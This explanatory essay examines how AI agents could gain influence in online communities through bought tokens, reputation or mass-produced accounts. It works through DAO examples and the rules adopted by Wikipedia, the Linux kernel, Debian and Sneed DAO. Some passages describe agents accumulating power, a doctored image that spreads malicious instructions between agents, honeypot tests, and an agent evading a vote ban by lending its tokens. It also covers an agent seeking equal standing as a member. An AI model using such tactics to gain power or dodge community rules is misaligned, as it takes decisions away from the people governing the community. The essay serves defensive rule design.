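# Preventing AI agents from gaining governance influence through purchase, reputation or computing power

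## What governance influence is and how an AI agent can gain it

Governance influence is the power to affect a community's binding decisions through votes, office or recognised standing. Many online communities govern themselves. Volunteer editors of an online encyclopedia choose administrators, and maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes enter the software. Members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), a group that runs its votes and funds through programs on a blockchain, decide how to spend a common treasury. People have always competed for influence in such communities, and some have cheated. AI systems that can open accounts, submit work, pay and vote give whoever runs them a new way to compete. A community that wants to keep these systems out must define what it forbids.

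Here, an AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues tasks and takes actions, such as posting, paying or voting, without a human approving each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that runs and pays for it. Researchers disagree about what separates agents from ordinary software. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely used products and includes a system only if it needs little human oversight and can break a high-level goal into steps, change its surroundings through tools, and adapt to new tasks. Adaptability matters less in governance, since a program that can only vote may still decide a ballot. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) has a looser definition that fits better, defining an agent as a software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within some environment.

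Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" to mean only automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. A community can use the word the same way and object to votes that no person reviewed without settling whether the agent wants power.

Voting weight is how much one participant's vote counts. *SoK* (Kiayias and Lazos, 2022), a survey of blockchain governance, uses the term "voting weights" rather than "voting rights" because blockchain communities often give members different numbers of votes. It also separates the right to vote from the right to stand for election, and a rule about agents has to deal with both. Status is a recognised role that carries rights, such as member, maintainer or administrator. It can matter more than any vote. The maintainers of an open-source project decide what goes into the code even if the project never holds a ballot.

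Reputation is a recorded score or history that a community uses to decide whom to trust or empower. *Reputation* (De Filippi, Shimony and Tenorio-Fornés, 2021) points out that software can convert reputation directly into voting power or a claim on funds, or reputation can signal to other members that someone is trustworthy. An agent with no vote could therefore still sway a decision if members have learned to rely on its judgement.

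### What a vote counts

Communities commonly allot votes per person, per token or per reputation point.

National elections give each person one vote. Online votes usually give each account one vote instead, because the software can count accounts but cannot identify who controls them. Kiayias and Lazos found in 2022 that hardly any blockchain platform could enforce one vote per person.

A governance token is a tradable digital unit that gives its holder votes in a DAO. If each token carries one vote, a voter's power depends on how much money they have put in or borrowed when the software records balances. *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) found 208 different voting formulas in use. The most common, which weights votes in proportion to token balance, appeared in about 54% of the proposals it studied. This rule is simple to run but tends to concentrate power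 among a few large holders.

Reputation voting gives members voting power based on how other members judge their past contributions. De Filippi and colleagues report that in DAO frameworks such as Aragon, DAOstack and Moloch, reputation often sets a member's voting weight, and members can vote to grant someone points or take them away. Judging contributions takes effort. Currynomics, a project used as a case in *Designing a Token Economy* (2026), rejected reputation voting because it would have needed extra mechanisms for assessing reputation.

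The running example is an invented community of 1,000 human members, of whom 100 vote in a typical ballot. Its treasury contains $200,000. It has issued 1,000,000 tokens, which trade at $1 each, and the voters hold 60,000 of them. This is a token turnout of 6%, close to the average of about 5% that Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026) cite for real DAOs in *Concave is the New Linear*. The community also awards ten reputation points for each contribution that other members accept, and the 100 voters have 8,000 points between them.

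Suppose these members must pick one use for a $50,000 grant, and the option with the most votes wins.

| Option | Members in favour | Tokens they hold | Reputation points they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses for new members | 55 | 9,000 | 1,500 |
| Buying back tokens to raise the price | 15 | 38,000 | 1,000 |
| A security audit of the software | 30 | 13,000 | 5,500 |
| Total | 100 | 60,000 | 8,000 |

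The same people with the same opinions fund the courses under one vote per person, the buy-back under one vote per token, and the audit under one vote per reputation point.

Now an operator adds a fourth option, to pay the $50,000 to the operator's own company. No member supports it. If nobody else's vote changes, the option wins with 56 votes under the per-person rule, 38,001 tokens under the token rule, or 5,501 points under the reputation rule. The tokens would cost about $38,000, less than the grant, although an order that large might well raise the price. The 56 accounts might cost almost nothing if the community requires only an email address to join.

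### Three routes to influence

An operator can get those votes through purchase, reputation or computing power. These routes do not match the three voting rules one to one.

Governance influence is easiest to buy where tokens carry votes. *SoK* (2024), a review of attacks on DAOs, likens governance tokens to company shares because they trade on an open market and whoever buys them acquires votes. A snapshot, which records balances at one moment, fixes each voter's weight for the ballot, so a buyer needs the tokens only at that moment and may borrow them instead. Kiayias and Lazos describe an attack on Beanstalk in which the attacker used a flash loan (one taken out and repaid within a single transaction) to obtain a majority of the governance tokens, passed a malicious proposal and quickly put it into effect. They remark that the voting mechanism itself worked well, but the weights did not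 reflect the community.

An AI agent can make such a purchase without human involvement. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, explains that whoever holds a private key, the secret that signs transactions, controls the assets, and some agents sign for themselves. Money can also buy influence where each person has one vote. The operator in the example could offer money to 56 of the 900 members who don't normally vote.

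An agent can gain influence through reputation by having a record that the community rewards. It can build one honestly by fixing bugs, correcting articles or reviewing proposals. Because the community benefits from this work, this route is much harder to object to than a bribe. A good record can also lead to status, when members choose a reliable contributor as administrator or maintainer. An operator can skip the work by buying an established account, but the record then describes someone else's conduct. Agents may soon have portable records. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) describes ERC-8004, a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that would set up public registries of agents' identities, their reputations and the validation of their actions.

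An operator with enough computing power can run many accounts at once, or produce more contributions from one account than any volunteer could. In the example community, earning 5,501 points takes 551 accepted contributions. A person would need years of evenings to produce that many, while a fleet of agents might need only days, and the bottleneck would then be the members who review the work.

In some blockchains, a participant's share of the network's computing power carries decision rights, an arrangement Kiayias and Lazos list as "mining-based suffrage". It is doubtful that much real governance happens this way. Martin Florian, reviewing a draft of the entry by De Filippi and colleagues, objected that Bitcoin mining determines which transactions count, while a handful of core developers do most of what governing there is. For most communities, the main concern is that an agent could use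 computing power indirectly, to run accounts and make contributions.

### The Sybil attack

Each of these routes becomes easier to use, or harder to detect, if one operator can pose as many members. A Sybil attack is an attempt to gain disproportionate influence by controlling many identities that appear to be separate participants. The term dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which examines how a computer on a network could tell whether two strangers are different participants. Douceur distinguished entities, the actual participants, from identities, the names under which they appear. He wrote about machines that share storage and processing, not about voting, but anyone who has to count participants they cannot see faces the same problem.

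Suppose a community makes every newcomer pass a test that uses computation, storage, bandwidth or some other resource. Douceur proved that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can present at least ρ identities. If an ordinary member's laptop can pass the test, an operator with 500 times that laptop's computing power can pass it as 500 members. Making the test harder does not help, because it excludes the weakest members before it stops the attacker.

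The result gets worse if newcomers take the test at different times, because the attacker can then reuse the same resources for one false identity after another, without limit. Nearly every community admits people this way, as they arrive.

Vouching does not solve the problem either. If the example community admitted anyone vouched for by three existing members, an operator with three accounts inside could admit any number of others. Douceur concluded that Sybil attacks are always possible without a central authority to certify identities, except under unrealistic assumptions.

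Douceur opened his paper by quoting Judith Donath's remark that, some claim, one can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Time and energy seriously limited a human with a dozen false accounts, since each account needed its own plausible posts and habits. An agent can do this work for as long as its operator pays for computing. This is an inference from what agents can do, and Douceur's proofs do not depend on it, but it explains why an old problem has become more pressing.

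The voting rule determines whether false accounts add votes. If each account gets one vote, 56 accounts get 56 votes. If each token gets one vote, splitting tokens among accounts hides the owner but adds no votes, because 10,000 tokens carry 10,000 votes whether they are in one wallet or a hundred. Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer (2022) note in *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* that one entity can control several blockchain addresses, so outsiders cannot always work out how power is really distributed.

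Voting rules meant to limit the influence of rich token holders can reward them for splitting their tokens across wallets. Under quadratic voting, a wallet gets the square root of its token balance in votes, so 10,000 tokens in one wallet yield 100 votes. The same tokens split evenly among 100 wallets yield 10 votes per wallet, or 1,000 in all. Bennett and colleagues give the general formula, in which a holder who splits *w* tokens evenly among *n* wallets casts √(*nw*) votes, √*n* times as many as with one wallet. The case for quadratic voting assumed that each voter had a single identity.

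Reputation looks harder to game. De Filippi and colleagues argue that where influence is proportional to contribution, a person gains nothing by splitting the same work among fifty accounts. This holds only if the score measures real contributions, and accounts under one operator can praise each other's work. Florian thought the draft's optimism unwarranted and cited earlier theoretical work suggesting that a Sybil-proof reputation system may be impossible without some central trusted point. Proportionality also doesn't limit how much one account can contribute, which matters particularly for agents, because an operator who can buy 551 good contributions doesn't need false accounts.

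The obvious defense against Sybil attacks is proof of personhood, a check that an account belongs to a human who has no other account in the same system. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), identity checks clash with the privacy norms of blockchain communities, and existing ways of easing this conflict are imperfect.

### Acting for itself or for its operator

An agent serves its operator when it votes, posts or buys on the operator's instructions. It acts on its own behalf when it holds tokens, reputation or status itself and nobody has told it how to use them. Algithami makes a related technical distinction between delegated execution and autonomous signing. Both kinds of system exist. According to *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026), agents on the UOMI Network vote on behalf of token holders under rules fixed in advance. These agents are delegates, a term for any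 person or agent whom someone else has authorised to vote in their place. *Slaying the Dragon* describes a more ambitious project, Ailve DAO, in which an AI agent manages all proposals, including voting, and pays out funds automatically.

It can be unclear whether an agent that votes on instructions is carrying out a person's choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI", so the instructions may have come from another agent working on a vague request from a person who never thought about the ballot.

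Suppose two agents in the example community each hold 5,000 tokens. One has an operator who bought the tokens and dictates its votes. The other earned its tokens through paid tasks, and its operator told it to make itself useful but has never mentioned voting. They look identical in the tally, where each is a key with 5,000 votes. If the community bans only agents that act for themselves, any operator can give an agent a one-line voting instruction and call it a tool. If it bans only operators from voting through agents, the agent that nobody instructed can keep voting. A rule meant to limit agents' influence will often have to cover both, even if the community later makes an exception for a member who only wants help casting a single vote.

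A cap on the combined voting weight of all agents can be applied without investigating motives. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) defines the cap as a maximum fraction τ of total voting power and reports that no current DAO enforces one. A cap of one tenth of the 60,000 votes cast would allow agents 6,000 votes, so the two agents with 10,000 would exceed it regardless of who was instructing them. The community would have to know which voters are agents, however, and most of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI.

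## Deciding whether AI agents should hold any influence

If a community excludes agents, it loses whatever they would have contributed, and someone has to work out which members are agents. Each of the main arguments for exclusion relies on a fact about agents, such as how cheaply an operator can copy them, and applies only under voting rules where that fact matters. An encyclopedia and a DAO may therefore have good reasons to decide differently.

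### Copying

One vote per person works partly because nobody can quickly create more voters. A child takes about eighteen years to reach voting age and may not vote as the parents want. If each AI agent had a vote, an operator could gain extra votes by starting more copies of a program. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes easy duplication as a fundamental fact about software-based AI, and notes that it spreads the vast cost of training a system over millions of instances.

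In the example community, about 100 people vote, so an operator who registers 101 agents can outvote all of them. A rival can then register 202, and each operator has reason to keep adding agents until the next batch costs more than the decision is worth. When the vote decides a $50,000 grant, the result depends on which operator will spend more on computing, and the 100 people no longer affect it. Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman have raised this problem for democracy in general in their work on digital minds (minds that run on computers).

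This is a very strong argument against one vote per running copy, but it hardly applies to other voting rules. Copying an agent gains no votes when each token carries one vote. A community could also give all copies of a system a single vote between them, but it would then have to decide when two agents count as the same. Two instances of one model with different instructions and a year of different memories may disagree about everything, and two agents from rival companies may follow the same operator's orders.

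*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes markets where agents bid for shared resources. Each user receives the same starting budget for all their agents, so running more agents doesn't increase the budget. A community could treat votes the same way, so that a person with forty agents would still have one vote and the agents would have none of their own.

### Buying power and compounding it

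The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that money should buy some goods and not others. He called the forbidden trades "blocked exchanges" and included the purchase of political power among them. Tomašev and colleagues cite a related criticism of DAOs, which is that states help stop people from turning certain things into commodities, and an unrestricted spread of DAOs might undermine that role.

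Agents make this concern more pressing in communities that reward work. A rich person who wants standing in an online encyclopedia has to spend evenings editing or find people willing to do it. An agent's operator can pay for computing instead. Members can reasonably object that they meant to honour dedication and that the operator has bought a substitute for it.

A DAO with one vote per token can't use Walzer's argument to exclude only agents, because it already lets anyone buy votes. If the votes an agent gets by buying 5,000 tokens are illegitimate, so are the votes everyone else bought. The argument gives the DAO a reason to abandon token voting.

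A token community does have reason to fear that influence will compound. Suppose a bloc of agents holds 31,000 of the 60,000 tokens that vote in the example community, and proposes to award itself $10,000 from the treasury. The proposal passes by 2,000 votes. The bloc spends the money on 10,000 more tokens, at $1 each, from members who never vote, and then makes the same proposal again.

| Awards won | Bloc's tokens | Bloc's share of votes cast | Extra opposing votes needed to stop the next award |
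|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31,000 | 52% | 2,001 |
| 1 | 41,000 | 59% | 12,001 |
| 5 | 81,000 | 74% | 52,001 |
| 20 | 231,000 | 89% | The treasury is empty |

The members' own treasury pays for the votes that defeat them. In a real market, buying on this scale would raise the token price, so each award would buy fewer votes and the process would slow. As the treasury drains, however, other holders may sell, which would make votes cheap again. The members could also stop the process early, since about 0.2% of their 940,000 unvoted tokens would have defeated the first award.

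A human bloc could do all of this, but agents would probably do it more thoroughly because they can vote in every ballot and don't have to spend any of the proceeds on living expenses. Where members award reputation points by vote, a bloc with 4,001 of the 8,000 points can award itself more without using the treasury.

### Weak accountability

Communities keep order partly by threatening members with the loss of something they value. A ban that hurts an editor who has spent six years building a reputation barely affects an operator who can open another account in a minute and run the same software through it.

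Blockchains make punishment even harder. A website can revoke a password, but a private key is what Algithami calls a bearer asset, which its holder can pass on. By the time a community decides to punish a wallet, the operator may have moved the tokens to a new one. Finalised transactions can't be reversed, so catching the culprit after a fraudulent grant doesn't recover the money.

The law may not help much. Hammond and colleagues point out that possibly neither an agent's developer nor its user is liable for a harm that they didn't intend and couldn't reasonably have been expected to foresee, and that there is little case law on what they should expect. When several agents contribute to a harm, a court must also divide the responsibility. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a coordinated group of agents as one accountable entity, much as the law treats a company, and giving agents credentials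 that regulators can revoke.

These objections apply to any account that nobody is accountable for, including many human accounts. An agent whose named operator has left a $10,000 deposit is easier to punish than an anonymous person with a free email address. A community that cares mainly about accountability should therefore set the same requirements for humans and agents.

### When many voters share one judgement

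Even if every agent were honest and had an answerable operator, a large number of them could make a community's decisions worse. The reason comes from the Condorcet jury theorem, published in 1785. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is right with the same probability, above one half, and the voters err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy approaches certainty as the group grows.

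Take three voters who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 0.216. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. For 101 voters, the same reasoning means adding up the probabilities of every outcome with at least 51 correct votes:

P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.98

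Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. When each of the 101 voters is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time because their mistakes mostly cancel out. If the voters are instead 101 copies that always agree, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 60% of the time.

A bloc of copies does much of this damage with far less than a majority. Suppose 70 independent people and 31 identical agents vote, and each is right 60% of the time. When the agents are right, the correct side almost always wins. When they are wrong, 51 of the 70 people must be right to outvote them, which happens about 2% of the time. The group's accuracy falls to about 61%, hardly better than letting one agent decide. With 91 people and 10 agents, the group's accuracy is about 92%.

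Real agents will not agree perfectly. Algithami notes that a language model's outputs vary from run to run even when its inputs are identical. This variation is of limited help, because a model that has learned something false about a piece of software will mostly repeat the same mistake in different words if asked 101 times.

Some evidence suggests that agents built on the same or similar models share errors and dispositions. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, giving them common biases and security flaws, although they add that cheaper competitors have begun to appear. They also describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of agents played a repeated cooperation game and passed successful strategies to later generations. Agents running on Claude cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time throughout. Those on GPT-4 started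 at around 70% and declined, and those on Gemini often fell below 60%. These models are now old and the game was artificial, but the result suggests that a community that admits many agents built on one model also takes on that model's tendencies.

Shared flaws also help attackers. Gu and colleagues, whose work the same report covers, found that one doctored image could spread malicious instructions through a network of up to a million agents as they exchanged routine messages. An attacker might capture a ballot by exploiting a weakness in the agents already voting, without running any of their own.

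The jury argument has limits. People are not independent either, since they read the same forum and follow the same prominent members, so 98% is a best case. Agents may also be better judges. A bloc that was right 99% of the time would outperform the 101 people, and a single agent that was right 80% of the time would outperform a committee of eleven, whose majority would be right about 75% of the time. The theorem also doesn't apply to disputes with no correct answer. Members who disagree about whether to spend a grant on courses or on a token buy-back mostly want different things, and the objection to a bloc there is that it takes the decision away from them.

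### What research says about accumulated power

Three works from 2025 describe how AI systems, or the people who run them, might turn a small advantage into a large one. All three have a broader scope than community governance and contain much more argument than measurement.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a loop in which wealthy users buy more capable agents, which then gain them more wealth. The first step is easy to believe, and for the second they cite preliminary studies in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They don't mention anyone in those studies reinvesting the gains over many rounds, so the complete loop remains a prediction. They propose giving all users equal budgets, but acknowledge that this remedy is incomplete because a better agent may bid more cleverly with the same money.

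Hammond and colleagues call a similar concern "agentic inequality". Someone with stronger agents, or more of them, might out-argue or exploit everyone else. They expect the gap to widen where users can make a system perform better by paying for more computing when they use it. In a community, two members with one vote each could then have very different chances of getting a proposal through. They also mention a small real case in which bots added to an online forum to improve discussion ended up talking among themselves and sidelining the people, even though the bots had no vote. In their February 2025 report, they said that most of the risks it catalogues had not yet emerged.

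Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go furthest in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that institutions serve people both because people vote and make choices and because institutions need their labour. AI could weaken that need for labour, since anyone can replicate AI labour for the price of computing. Economic power can then be used to shape policy in ways that bring more economic power, even if no AI system is plotting to take over. As evidence, they cite tobacco companies, which used their money for decades to influence governments and public attitudes, and states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and respond to them less.

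These precedents show that money influences rules and that dependence matters, but not how fast AI would change either of these. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a related one, points out that such accounts assume AI progress continues without interruption while people gradually lose power.

For a community, the argument about dependence may matter more than the one about votes. Suppose agents came to do 80% of the accepted work in the example project, and the members passed a rule that the agents' operators disliked. If the operators threatened to withdraw the agents, the members might well back down, even though no agent had voted. A ban on voting would not prevent this. To stay independent, the project would need enough people who could still maintain the software themselves.

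### The case for letting agents in

The most practical argument for admitting agents is that few people take part. In the example community, 900 of 1,000 members don't vote, and those who do may not have read the proposals. An agent can read every proposal and check each one's budget against the treasury. Despite their warnings, Hammond and colleagues think that delegating to agents might make it easier to represent people's interests and allow collective decisions on a larger scale.

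But low turnout also makes the community easy to capture, and agents' votes fix this only if they reflect what absent members want. An agent that votes on no member's behalf raises the turnout figure without representing anyone. Agents that do vote for absent members need their own limits, which a later section covers. Adding agents also can't replace members arguing with each other and deciding together, which gives them better reason to accept a result they opposed.

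A second argument is that AI systems may have interests of their own. If an agent can fare well or badly, and a community votes on whether to delete it, giving it no say is somewhat troubling. Whether any current system has such interests is an open question. Behaviour is poor evidence, because a system trained on human writing can produce a plea for survival whether or not it has interests. The possibility still deserves some weight, but it supports protecting agents more clearly than giving them a vote. Children and animals have interests, and most societies protect them by law and through human representatives. A community could likewise require a good reason for deleting an agent, or appoint a member to speak for it. Copying is a problem here too, because if every copy has interests, an operator can quickly create a large constituency.

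Perhaps the most serious objection to exclusion is that a community should judge members by what they do. A ban would take standing away from a careful agent that has fixed 200 bugs but not from a person who takes bribes. Most of the dangers described so far come from easy duplication, shared errors and a lack of anyone to hold responsible, rather than from being an AI system as such. A community could regulate each of those three problems directly.

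An agent's good conduct in small matters may not predict how it will act when a vote is worth $50,000. An operator can run an agent honestly for a year and change its instructions on the day of the ballot, so its record reflects instructions it no longer follows. People change too, but nobody can rewrite their aims in a few seconds. Hammond and colleagues suggest testing agents with "honeypots", situations that appear unmonitored and tempt them to misbehave. Such tests could catch an agent with bad dispositions but would miss a later change of instructions.

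Communities also use broad categories in other decisions because testing each person is burdensome and open to abuse. A voting age of 18 excludes some 16-year-olds who would vote thoughtfully, and it admits some adults with poor judgment, yet most people prefer it to an exam that officials could rig. A rule barring AI agents from holding influence can be defended in a similar way if it is easier to tell agents from people than to judge their conduct. It is doubtful that this is easier at present, because many widely used agents don't disclose that they are AI.

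### Property without a vote

A middle position would let agents own things but not govern. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that giving capable AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue would make people safer. Without these rights, an AI system with its own goals has little to gain from dealing peacefully with people, who may shut it down or take what it has, so each side has a reason to strike first. The rights would let the two sides trade, which gives both something to lose from conflict. The argument concerns private-law rights, so someone can accept it and still deny agents the vote.

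How easily a community can pay agents for work without giving them influence depends on how it allocates votes. An encyclopedia or an open-source project can do this. In a DAO where each token is a vote, an agent that earns 5,000 tokens also gets 5,000 votes. To prevent this, the DAO would have to pay agents in something else, such as an ordinary digital currency or a separate non-voting token, or ignore votes from tokens that agents hold. An agent could get around that last rule by lending its tokens to its operator just before the snapshot, and the operator could vote with them as a human member.

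Property is also insecure if its owner has no say in governance, because the members could vote to confiscate every agent's balance. This insecurity would undermine the peaceful incentives that Salib and Goldstein hope for, since an AI system would have little reason to rely on rights that a majority can cancel at any time. A community that takes their argument seriously would need to protect agents' holdings from an ordinary vote, for example with a guaranteed right to withdraw them. Agents with money would still have some political influence, because they could pay for campaigns or fund sympathetic members' work. Kulveit and colleagues worry about economic power shaping policy in this way.

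### The choices open to a community

Full exclusion bars agents from voting, holding office and earning reputation that counts. It suits communities with one vote per person, where copying agents does the most damage and members already think of a vote as belonging to someone. Its weakness is that agents are hard to detect, so honest operators will declare their agents and leave while dishonest ones stay hidden. Whoever decides which members are agents also gains power over the electoral roll. Kulveit and colleagues warn, in a broader context, that using one institution to restrain another can leave the first more vulnerable. A committee that can remove members as suspected machines would be an obvious target for capture. The next section considers how to word such a rule and includes a motion from Sneed DAO.

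A capped share lets agents vote but limits their combined share of the votes. In the jury calculation, ten identical agents among 101 voters reduced the group's accuracy from 98% to about 92%, a loss some communities might accept in return for more participation. The cap protects least when people are closely divided. If 91 people split 48 to 43, ten agents voting together can reverse the result. A cap makes the most sense in token communities, which don't object in principle to bought votes but have reason to stop a bloc from compounding its gains.

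Under an advice-only rule, agents may review proposals, find errors and argue in the forum, but their votes don't count. This keeps much of the benefit of their participation and leaves the decision with people. Advice still influences decisions, though, and it can mislead members without any bad intent. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles. By the eighth rewrite, the share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text had fallen from about 96% to under 60%. Newer models may do better, but members who vote based on an agent's summary of another agent's summary should at least have a link to the original proposal.

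Equal standing gives agents the same rights as people. To offer it safely, a community must tie each agent's vote to something an operator can't multiply, and must find someone who will take responsibility for the agent's conduct.

In a community with open registration and one vote per account, the arguments favour letting agents advise but not vote or hold office. The case for excluding them is weaker in a token community, where a cap fits the existing rules better than a ban. In both, exclusion is easier to undo than equal standing, because members can admit agents later by an ordinary vote, whereas agents who already have equal standing may have enough votes to block a reversal.

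## Writing a rule on what agents may not hold

A community that decides to let agents advise but not vote will find few existing rules to copy when it writes its own. Most communities with rules about AI have so far regulated the work people submit. Those rules still affect governance, because accepted work leads to standing in the community, but they differ greatly in what they withhold from agents.

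### Accounts and tasks on Wikipedia

Wikipedia regulated automated editors long before language models could write articles. Its May 2024 bot policy defines a bot as a program that needs no further human decisions once launched. The operator must run it from a separate account with a name that makes the automation obvious. The operator must also get approval for each task from the Bot Approvals Group, a committee of technically skilled editors, which usually asks for a supervised trial first. If the group has approved a bot to remove deleted categories from articles, the operator must apply again before using the bot to remove deleted files.

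Wikipedia's bot policy has no clause on voting, but a bot's vote would still break it because a bot account may only carry out its approved tasks. The bot also counts as an alternative account of its operator, so if both voted, one person would be voting twice, which Wikipedia's separate rules on multiple accounts forbid. The eligibility rules for board elections at the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, have explicitly excluded bot accounts.

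The policy allows only existing administrators to run bots with administrator rights. If the community removes an operator's administrator rights, the bot loses them at the same time. Other communities could borrow this principle, since it prevents operators from using an agent to gain an office that members never gave them.

In March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits editors from using large language models to generate or rewrite article text. Editors may still ask a model to suggest refinements to their own writing, provided that they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model for translation under separate guidance. Quartz reports that the vote was 40 to 2, and *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) describes overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.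 The vote came shortly after TomWikiAssist, a suspected agent, had written several articles. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, told Adair that an agent can cause disruption on a much larger scale than a human editor.

This guideline covers articles, but editors settle disputes and choose administrators on discussion pages. According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, editors may strike out or collapse comments that a model has obviously generated, because a comment that doesn't express a person's thoughts is useless in a discussion. Administrators may block people who keep posting such comments. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces wording that also covers nominations and opening statements, so the rule restricts who can start a decision as well as who can argue about one. The word "obviously" weakens the rule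 considerably, since an operator can avoid the rule by making the comments sound more human.

### Signatures and credit

Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, add a "Signed-off-by" line to every patch (a proposed code change). With this line, a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents to add the line, on the ground that only humans can legally certify the statement. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An agent looking for bugs may write a fix and identify the maintainers who should receive it, but a person must send it.

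It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the Linux kernel document to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers. Sasha Levin had pushed for a written consensus there and promised to draft one, but did not commit to enforcing it. The maintainers also wanted contributors to disclose their tools, so an earlier version of the document asked for an "Assisted-by" tag. A later version has no such section and refers readers to separate guidelines on generated content.

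A signature rule is easy to apply because every patch either has a human's signature or doesn't. It also means that someone can lose their standing over a bad patch. But it does not stop the operator from gaining influence. An operator who signs 500 good patches that an agent wrote gets the credit and may become a maintainer as a result.

Academic journals have a similar rule about authorship. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy and integrity. It also asks authors to disclose their use of AI. This reason for excluding chatbots doesn't depend on how well they write, so it will still apply when models improve, whereas a ban based on poor quality might become outdated. Communities should consider this when they explain their own rules.

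The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), which develops technical standards, refuses direct contributions from AI even when it knows who deployed the agent. Its main objection is that nobody can determine who owns the rights to text or code that a model has produced. That is a serious problem for a technical standard that many companies will build on, but it hardly matters for a vote, because nobody needs to license a vote.

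### Debian's choice of responsibility over a ban

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a widely used Linux-based operating system. Its developers can settle project-wide questions by a general resolution. They rank the options on the ballot, and an option that beats every other in a head-to-head count wins. In August 2026, when Debian had 1,045 developers, they voted on eight proposals about AI. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) records the proposals in full, along with the vote counts.

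| Proposal | What it would do | For and against, compared with "none of the above" | For and against, compared with the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No AI contributions | Ban them in the Social Contract, one of Debian's founding documents | 144 to 257 | 115 to 287 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Ask contributors to disclose substantial AI help | 267 to 139 | 148 to 203 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Require people to write all messages to other people themselves, and to disclose any AI use | 176 to 230 | 127 to 272 |
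| 4. Accept for Debian's own work | Require submitters to sign and submit personally, and ask them to mark AI-assisted work | 259 to 146 | 115 to 232 |
| 5. Responsible use (winner) | Apply existing standards, with voluntary disclosure | 281 to 126 | – |
| 6. Cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI, with voluntary disclosure | 276 to 133 | 130 to 210 |
| 7. Humans create Debian | Refuse AI output but allow AI for research and criticism | 213 to 192 | 139 to 251 |
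| 8. Avoid AI for the climate's sake | State a position without imposing a ban | 225 to 176 | 154 to 244 |

The ban needed three votes in favour for each vote against, because it would have changed the Social Contract, and it failed to get even a simple majority. Proposal 2 came closest to beating the winner. Both texts hold contributors responsible for what they submit and call for a human to be accountable for automated processes. They differ most clearly on disclosure. Proposal 2 said contributors should disclose when AI had produced a significant part of their work, while the winning text only encourages them to.

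Under the winning text, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", Debian neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI tools. Contributors should understand, review and test a model's output before submitting it, and must not give confidential material to outside AI services. Anyone planning a bulk action, such as filing hundreds of bug reports, should first discuss it and seek consensus. A human should oversee any such automated process and remain "accountable for its behavior and output". Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that the policy adds no new check. Reviewers still cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a change, and contributors do not have to disclose it.

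The resolution governs contributions and does not mention who may vote, but contributions can lead to a vote through Debian's membership process. A newcomer typically begins by preparing software packages that an existing developer checks and uploads. After building a record, the newcomer can apply to become a developer, which brings a vote. Someone could therefore earn a vote largely through AI-written work without disclosing the use of AI. Supporters of the ban also worried that newcomers who depend on models never learn enough to replace the experienced developers who burn out.

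An agent would have trouble following this path itself, because applicants must also prove their identity, normally through existing developers who have verified who holds the applicant's cryptographic key. Debian could safely adopt a permissive rule on contributions partly because this separate check protects its votes. If a community that gives a vote to anyone with an email address adopted the same resolution, it would still have no protection against agents that vote.

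### Equal standing at Sneed DAO

Sneed DAO runs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain. Its members vote with neurons, which are amounts of tokens they have staked, or locked up, in exchange for votes. In March 2026 an AI agent named Jmai asked the members, in *Motion to Formally Recognize AI Agents as Participating Members of Sneed DAO*, to affirm that agents with staked neurons may take part in governance "on equal footing with human members". Jmai had already registered a name, sent messages, tipped other users and voted on forum posts with a neuron. It's unclear how much of the motion was Jmai's own initiative and how much came from its builder, Passion Planet. It's also unclear whether the members adopted the motion, because the published version doesn't give a result.

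The result may have mattered less than it seems, because the software in a token-governed organisation checks whether a voter controls a stake, not whether the voter is human. An agent with a neuron could already vote before the motion, and defeating the motion would not have stopped it unless members also changed how the software counts votes. Adoption would have mattered later, however, since an operator could cite the promise of equal footing when members proposed a cap on agents' votes.

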